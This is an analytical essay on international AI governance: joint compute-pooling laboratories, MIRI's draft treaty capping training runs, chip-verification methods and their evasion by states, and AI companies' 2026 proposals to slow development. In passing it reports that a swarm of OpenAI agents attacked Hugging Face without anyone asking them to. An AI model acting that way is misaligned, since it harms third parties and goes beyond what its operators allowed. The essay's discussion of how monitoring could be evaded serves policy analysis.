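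Dividing the benefits of AI like money ignores the fact that every member can use a copy of the same model. Suppose the three countries train one model together and all receive it. The largest owner gets a model trained with 100 units of compute instead of 75. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, it would have reached that level alone in less than four months. The smallest owner gets a model trained with ten times the compute it had, a level it would have taken about two and a half years to reach alone. Everyone may gain financially, but the largest owner gives up a fivefold advantage over its nearest rival for a few months' progress. A government that sees AI as a military race would refuse.

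It might accept if it feared the technology more than its rivals. Suppose a race carries a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys all the value, and the joint laboratory removes that risk without making the compute any more productive. With an equal split, the largest owner prefers the laboratory when

100 / 3 ≥ 75(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is at least about 56 percent.

If governments received access in proportion to their contributions, any reduction in risk would be enough reason to join. The rule for dividing benefits therefore affects how worried a government must be before it joins.

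### Pooling only new chips

Members could also keep their existing chips and contribute only some of the ones they buy in future. Governments would not have to seize data centers, and companies would not have to break contracts with customers. At the current rate of growth, a laboratory that received all the new chips would have most of the world's compute after one year. But in the example, the largest owner would have bought three-quarters of those chips. Giving them up would stop its growth, which for a frontier developer would be nearly as bad as losing the chips it already had.

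A smaller levy looks more realistic. If members contributed a tenth of their new chips, the laboratory would have about 6 percent of the world's compute after one year and 8.5 percent after two. That is close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, although the leading developers may have a larger share by then. A levy also lets members start small, as Brundage recommends. However, a cloud company would earn nothing from the chips it contributed unless members paid for them, whereas a chipmaker earns money from chips it sells to a laboratory. EuroHPC's members pay for computing time, and a joint AI laboratory would probably have to pay for it too.

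### Votes

If each country in the example had one vote, as at CERN, the two that supplied 15 and 10 percent could outvote the one that supplied 75 percent. If votes were proportional to contributions, the largest contributor would win every simple majority vote, and the others would in effect be supporting its national laboratory.

The members could require each decision to win both a majority of countries and a majority of contributions. Nothing would then pass without the largest owner, but that owner would always need one partner. This seems the fairest of the three rules, though it would make deadlock more likely. Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint one. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in a rival project. Governments would probably accept this for questions such as how a model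 should behave, but not for decisions about their own security.

The International Center for Future Generations proposes limiting governments to strategic decisions, partly because they might otherwise steer research money to their own companies. This could prevent much petty bargaining. But governments would still have to decide whether to train a more powerful model, which is the strategic decision they would be most likely to disagree on.

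### Secrets and the host country

All the proposals include protections against leaks. MAGIC would divide its staff into separate groups, isolate its computers from the internet and threaten leakers with prison. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrecy on this scale is possible because the Manhattan Project kept its work hidden even though it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb.

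The European design has an open tier and a secure tier. Juijn and colleagues would protect the secure tier against organized crime and most ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services, and strengthen it if the research became more valuable. Brundage would keep different teams from learning all of one another's algorithms, so that no single defector could take everything. But this would also limit how much the smaller members learn, and learning is one of their main reasons to join.

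Limiting a joint laboratory to safety research reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for making small models both safe and capable could also make the largest existing models more powerful. But private laboratories are also vulnerable to spies. Brundage says today's largest AI data centers are insecure and the secure ones are small, so a well-protected joint laboratory might lose fewer secrets than the companies do now.

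The laboratory's location matters because a host country could seize the facilities on its soil, as it could have under the Baruch Plan. The MAGIC proposal suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, but a stronger country could still pressure it. Juijn and colleagues allow for up to five campuses. With five equal campuses, a host that seized one would get a fifth of the compute, and the other members would keep the rest. Using many more sites would make seizing one less useful, but chips have to exchange data quickly during training, so spreading them across a continent would make training much slower.

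The largest contributor could keep its chips at home and let the other members use them. This would ease its fear of seizure, but in the example it could then leave at any time with its 75 percent. The others would therefore depend on its goodwill, which Abecassis and colleagues want their partners to avoid.

### One more competitor

Unless other developers stop, a joint laboratory adds one more competitor. It would bid for the same chips and researchers, and companies might work faster to stay ahead of it. Abecassis and colleagues accept this competition because they mainly want to protect the laboratory's partners from dependence on the United States and China. They also hope that competing for talent with a responsible laboratory would push others to behave better. This may happen, but their plan contains nothing that would make another country or company slow down.

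Brundage has a better answer, which is that a project far ahead of all the others could pause to solve a safety problem without being overtaken. But in the three-country example, each member would have to contribute about 43 percent of its compute before the laboratory had more than the largest owner kept for itself, and a comfortable lead would require more. Brundage also accepts that strong outside projects would limit how long the laboratory could pause.

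MAGIC avoids the problem by banning large training runs everywhere else. Most of the restraint on the race would come from the ban, which would need the same checks on chips with or without a joint laboratory. The laboratory would mainly give countries a reason to accept the ban, by promising them a share of what it built. That could be a very good offer for a country with little compute. A country that already has the best models would want security in return, and it could get that from the ban without giving the laboratory any chips.

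## A draft treaty to put AI chips under inspection

Governments could ban large training runs without building a joint laboratory. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft of such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and they want governments to prevent its creation until someone can make it safe, which might take decades. Under the agreement, owners would keep their AI chips, but inspectors would monitor nearly all of the chips.

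### What the draft forbids

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer would need permission for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for a smaller one. Nobody could add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty. Governments could not recall the many such models that are already public, but they could stop anyone from improving them much.

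Developers have already exceeded the main limit on training, which is 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it would need. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the run would use only methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions, even above the main limit, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

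Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or on one fast network, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

### How long a forbidden run would take

The formula for Iran's breakout time also gives how long a forbidden training run would take. Scher and colleagues assume an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations per second, which is half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

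| Size of run (FLOP) | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Permission needed above this | 7 days | 3 hours | 100 seconds |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of older models | 10 weeks | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Banned above this | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |

A developer that used 16-bit arithmetic and got less out of each chip might manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take 1,000 chips 29 days and 16 chips about five years. On either assumption, 16 chips are too slow to help a developer cheat much, but 1,000 are fast enough.

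A cheat could also try to link many small clusters. Sixty clusters of 16 chips each would finish the run in about 12 days if they worked together as well as a single cluster. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient, but researchers are improving the methods for doing it, so the draft bans that research.

### Better algorithms as a way around the cap

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a run that takes time *T* today will take

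*T* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, an estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. After three years the run would need 27 times less compute. Sixteen chips could then match today's 10^24 FLOP model in 27 days, or in 67 days at the slower speed. The estimate is uncertain, but even with *g* = 2 the two years would shrink to about three months.

To restore the two-year delay after three years of such progress, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to about 0.6. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

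Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. A similar discovery during the treaty would use up almost two years' worth of the safety margin at once, perhaps before inspectors heard about it.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data center smaller and easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

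To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

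The ban would probably slow progress a lot, because most researchers want legal jobs and need large computers to test their ideas. But a few people with ordinary hardware could still work in secret, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and satellites can't detect a new algorithm the way they can detect a building or a power line. Inspectors could check only indirectly. If the medium-sized models they approved kept getting better for the same number of FLOP, they would know that people were breaking the ban.

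### What owners would keep and lose

All chips could remain privately owned. A large data center could stay where it is and keep running existing models for customers. Owners of clusters smaller than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The draft doesn't guarantee owners any payment. An appendix suggests that governments may buy chips, subsidize electricity for owners who cooperate, and pay a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. Buying the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion at that year's H100 price, so leaving them with their owners saves governments a great deal of money.

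But owners could lose much of the value of their chips even if they kept them. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. A frontier developer could not train its next model, and Nvidia could not design a better chip. The two governments could also limit how many chips manufacturers made each year. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but the draft includes no compensation for lost profits.

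Owners would also lose their chips if their government left the treaty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. This rule is much stricter than the Iran deal, which left stored centrifuges in Iran, but it may be impossible to enforce because a government determined to leave would still have the chips on its territory. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but does not require them.

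### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. They would also interview technicians, search satellite images for large power lines and waste heat, and visit suspicious sites, possibly including aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data center's power use.

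Under an appendix to the draft, officials would begin monitoring clusters with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take two years. The treaty text itself allows only 120 days for everything, which looks unrealistic given the appendix's schedule.

It isn't clear how large a data center must be for intelligence agencies to find it from outside. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A year earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Lisa Thiergart were more cautious. They thought a search for secret data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but advised against relying on it.

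Even a nearly complete search might not be enough. If inspectors found 99 percent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China, the remaining 6,600 could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days, or one of 10^26 FLOP in about 25 weeks. They would need roughly 8 megawatts, which is less than the sites that Scher and colleagues are confident could be found would use.

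The draft therefore does not rely only on registering new chips. Old chips wear out, so the danger from them would eventually shrink, but better algorithms would make the surviving ones more useful in the meantime.

### Following new chips

New chips are easier to follow. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and they depend on one company, ASML in the Netherlands, for their most advanced machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. Production would have to stop wherever they could not do this.

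Most of these plants are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would not want it to sign a treaty as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Once a chip is in a data center, inspectors can count it and point a camera at it. In future, a server might also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometers away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could use it to reply while the chip was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a well-funded government,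 and expect secure chips to take at least two years to develop.

### Telling training from running a model

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. One method is to account for each chip's time. At the draft's assumed speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data center with 100,000 H100s supplies 72 million chip-hours in a month, so the owner could hide a forbidden run in 0.4 percent of them. To rule that out, the owner would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the chip-hours.

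Inspectors could check the owner's records by repeating some of the jobs on a computer that both sides trusted. If they repeated a random 1 percent of jobs, and the owner had disguised a forbidden run as 300 ordinary jobs, the chance of missing every one would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. With ten large jobs instead, the chance would be about 90 percent. Inspectors would therefore have to check large jobs much more often.

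A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. During training, chips keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full exchange might be 200 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending a customer a page of text over the same connection would take a tiny fraction of a second. With slow connections, a data center could still serve customers but could not train efficiently.

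Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and inspectors do not have to see any code. Their example allows fast connections within groups of 128 chips and slow ones between groups. Groups that size would be too large under the 2025 draft's lower cap, because 128 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about three months. Smaller groups might make the largest existing models slow or expensive to run.

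Inspectors might also recognize training from a data center's power use. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, published in March 2026, suggests giving them temporary access to sample jobs so that they could learn the usual power patterns. An owner who knew the test could try to disguise training, so power use would be weak evidence without other checks.

### Devices that report without revealing

Some of these checks would expose a company's code or a government's secrets. Researchers hope special hardware could establish compliance without showing inspectors anything else. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two ways to do this, which differ mainly in where the hardware goes.

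Both depend on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a larger set of data. It does not reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data, the string no longer matches. Hardware in the data center would make commitments to the code and data its chips used. The owner would later load the originals, in encrypted form, into a neutral data center that the two countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the originals matched the commitments, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result.

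In one version, the AI chips themselves generate the commitments, using security features that some Nvidia chips already have. Adding new features would take several years and require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Each country might suspect the other of building in a secret way around the rules, because nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

In the other version, separate devices record the traffic between chips. These devices can be much simpler than AI chips, and older factories could make them while both countries watched. Harack and colleagues think the devices might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months with a focused effort, but they say the cost and time needed to use them on a large scale are unknown.

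Scher and Thiergart describe an intermediate option, a secure processor sealed in a case with the AI chip. If anyone opened the case, the chip would destroy itself. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

| Task | Possible now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Reporting rules, sales records, satellites, visits | Chips that securely report their location |
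| Follow new chips | Inspectors at factories, a register, cameras | Tamper-proof chips that need fewer visits |
| Detect forbidden training | Inspectors on site, slower connections, switching chips off | Secure logs, repeating jobs on a trusted computer |
| Protect secrets | Security features on some chips, unproven against governments | Network recorders, a neutral data center |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that an agreement must cover small sites as well as large ones and must protect even military secrets. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term because they think inspectors with enough access could make up for missing technology. Both views may be right. A treaty that started now could probably work at most commercial sites, but only with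 foreign inspectors constantly present and many chips switched off. Owners would lose privacy and income because the technology is missing.

Harack and colleagues also find that states could already verify an agreement to pool compute, because members of a joint institution can see what it does with its machines. Pooling is therefore the easiest agreement to check, but the largest owners of compute have little reason to accept it.

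### Who decides and who enforces

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that ran the treaty. The council could add members later, but all its decisions would have to be unanimous. Each member could also veto decisions by the technical staff.

A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. This rule weakens the inspections because the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but that treaty makes a surprise inspection much harder to block. The draft's rule is closer to the Security Council veto that Baruch wanted to remove. However, a great power that refused an inspection would give the others a strong reason to suspect it. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other, and the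 draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

Punishments begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb it, and would not need the council's permission. The other members promise not to retaliate if the attack is limited and proportionate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

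The threat might well deter a small country outside the treaty. It would be much less believable between the United States and China, since bombing a data center could start a nuclear war. The threat might also discourage countries from declaring their chips. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of monitored facilities is that other countries could disable them more easily. The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites give governments a reason to take that possibility seriously.

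### The argument that better monitoring exposes more

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that improving AI verification can make agreement harder. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes how the general conflict between transparency and security could escalate. A government fears that inspection data will reveal secrets, so it limits the data it shares, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand more thorough inspection, which makes the first government more afraid.

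AI could speed up this cycle because it can extract more from the same records. A log of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The other side could also store the records and analyze them years later with better systems. A government deciding what to disclose therefore has to guess what future AI could infer from it.

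Even with better instruments, governments might still disagree about how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments eventually agreed to a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

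Daley proposes that inspection systems reveal only whether a country is complying, and that the inspected country be able to check what data the systems collected and kept. The neutral data center would do roughly this, but he notes that nobody has shown it can withstand a hostile government. He also wants technical experts from both sides to test possible methods together before negotiations begin. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

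The 2025 draft does badly by Daley's standard. Its technical staff would pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments. This would give each government the most reassurance that the other isn't cheating, but also the most useful intelligence about its main rival. The draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, but governments would be most likely to cheat there.

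Daley gives the example of a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, without any cap. Even this would appeal only to governments that did not expect a small lead to become permanent, since a country that did would have no reason to warn its rival. Scher and colleagues would answer that the winner of a race to superintelligence would die along with everyone else, but this would affect a government's decision only if the government believed it.

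### The arguments about counting and cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to any such treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that AI cannot be counted and capped like a weapon, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They say in a note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

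The argument works well against a treaty on how people use AI, but less well against a cap on training, because inspectors can count chips and FLOP. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which also requires officials to know where chips are and who is using them. The smuggling they describe is a problem for both approaches, although their policy does not need China's consent.

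Their other main argument is that China would cheat. American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty at home, they write, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not obey it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. The Soviet germ weapons program is a good reason for caution, but the treaty it violated, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors. The 2025 draft would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centers, where they would not have to rely on Chinese courts.

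The objection is strongest for chips that inspectors never find, since they could do little about them. The example of the 6,600 missing chips suggests that a determined government could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP on a small scale. It would have much more trouble hiding a project large enough to compete with the biggest clusters of 2026. A higher cap would be easier to enforce but would also allow more dangerous models.

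Dodge and Hochberg add that China wants controls because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty, but they think the lead is worth little if the race ends in extinction. Dodge and Hochberg think moving as fast as possible is the only way to stay ahead of China. The two sides differ mainly over whether AI or China is the greater danger, so better inspection would not resolve their disagreement.

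### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be reason enough, since governments regulate nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks. But governments have known about such estimates for years, and many officials doubt them.

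In the meantime, they suggest that the two countries start with smaller steps, such as joint declarations and research on verification, then exchange confidential information about their data centers and announce large training runs in advance. Limits would come only after that, so each side could first test the other's good faith while giving up little. But these steps would take time, and the draft becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve.

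One of the draft's assumptions may already be out of date. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg report that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Negotiators would now have to consider limiting how companies run such models as well as how they train new ones, even though finding security flaws is not the same as building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect limits on running models to be much harder to check.

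## What AI companies have offered and what they hold back

The 2025 draft treaty would let owners keep their AI chips but take away much of the income they expect to earn from them. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their own work and called for rules that would slow everyone. They offered delays, access for outside evaluators and more information about their models. Neither offered to hand over compute, partly because of their contracts.

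### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the first half of that year it took in $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27 percent of the compute spending went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

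The company has promised to buy much more. In September Reuters saw a draft prospectus with at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the main terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Largely not; these are equipment leases |
| Google | $111.1 billion by 2033 | No; it pays the difference if it uses less |
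| Amazon | $110 billion by 2036 | No; similar terms |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion by 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Terms not reported |

Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the total whether or not it uses the computing. A later version of the prospectus put the company's long-term purchases and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that other published totals mix firm commitments with possible spending, which makes them hard to compare.

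Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so it has to keep growing quickly to pay for the compute it has ordered.

These contracts would make pooling very expensive for Anthropic. If it lent a tenth of its compute to a joint laboratory, it would still have to pay for that tenth. A cap on training would cost Anthropic less at first. If every developer stopped training large models at the same time, Anthropic could use the freed chips to serve more customers. But it signed the contracts expecting to sell better models, and demand for the existing ones might not grow enough to cover the payments.

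### Chip makers, cloud owners and lenders

A joint laboratory would be another customer for chip makers, but limits on chip production or on research into faster chips would hurt their business. Some now also depend on the financial success of AI developers. Broadcom needs Anthropic to keep paying its leases, and AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares.

The cloud owners have more complicated interests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). If Anthropic slowed down alone, they would still collect their payments, and Google's own laboratory might gain customers. If every developer slowed down, the cloud owners would lose some of the demand for new data centers, and their shares in developers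 would probably lose value.

A developer that wanted to lend rented chips to a joint laboratory would probably need the cloud owner's permission. Anthropic has begun to build its own data centers and lease chips directly, which may give it more freedom.

Lenders also have claims on some of the equipment. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Meta is financing Hyperion through a $27 billion joint venture that is 80 percent owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Exame's *Setor de IA assumiu dívidas de US$ 100 bi* (2025) reported that OpenAI's deals came to $1.4 trillion over eight years and that its partners had taken on $100 billion of debt to fulfill them. An owner would have to repay the lenders or get their consent before giving such equipment away.

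### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the most on record. The new shareholders have little control because the company's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

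Directors of ordinary American companies also have wide discretion over business decisions, including when to release a product, so their duties to shareholders are a weak excuse for refusing to delay a model. Those duties are a better reason for refusing to give away billions of dollars' worth of chips, because directors would struggle to defend the giveaway in court unless the company got something valuable in return.

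Investors didn't punish Anthropic for a short delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, when it announced that it had postponed training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

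### Anthropic's offers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his position in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

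He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

The evaluators have already produced useful information that counting chips could not have revealed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.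 So the trade-off between transparency and security can limit inspection even when a company has invited the inspectors.

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to press reports, the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

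Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, went further and outlined a law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer's safety measures would have to match its models' abilities, and it would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives this wait as about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

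Anthropic also acted alone in postponing the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would use the time to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behavior follows what its developers intend. It reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

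Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company never published the original date and alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share filing. A false statement in that filing could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, but a rival would have trouble using it as a reason to slow down too.

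### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic is also testing a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Suppose a developer takes *c* days to build each generation and must then wait *w* days before using it to build the next. It can produce at most

365 / (*c* + *w*)

generations a year. The building times below are invented:

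| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters while a generation takes months. A 90-day wait matters much more if AI speeds up the work, because it limits the developer to about four generations a year. But that is still twice the starting rate in this example, and the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves. So Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI has a good case when he objects in Common Dreams (2026) that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The developer would also have to separate safety research, which Anthropic's trial allows during the wait, from capabilities research, even though the same experiment can serve both.

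Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. A verified pause that included China would address only the first argument, so it isn't clear that he would support even a global halt. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

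Others doubt that Anthropic will fight for its own proposals. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill the company had actively supported contained none of them.

### OpenAI's offers

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

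On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two rules for the whole industry. The first would set limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes them as saying that without common standards, cautious companies would fall behind.

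To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

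Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity threshold could keep working as algorithms improved, because a stronger model would probably have a lower perplexity however little compute it took to train. But developers would all have to use the same test text, and none could have trained on it. Changes after pretraining can also make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. And inspectors would have to run the model, which exposes more than counting chips does.

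OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity results over time, although competitors could learn from them. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea", and the company has not committed to a specific limit.

Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's September essay but expected research to continue at the same speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This might reduce misuse, but the companies would still have the stronger models.

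### The missing offer and OpenAI's charter

Amodei's principles, OpenAI's two rules and the reported terms of the White House accord include no transfer of compute. Amodei came closest in September, when an interviewer in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he might accept "the right combination of governments", but that he didn't know about "handing over" and preferred oversight or joint governance. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, which would provide some money and influence but would not transfer any chips.

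OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

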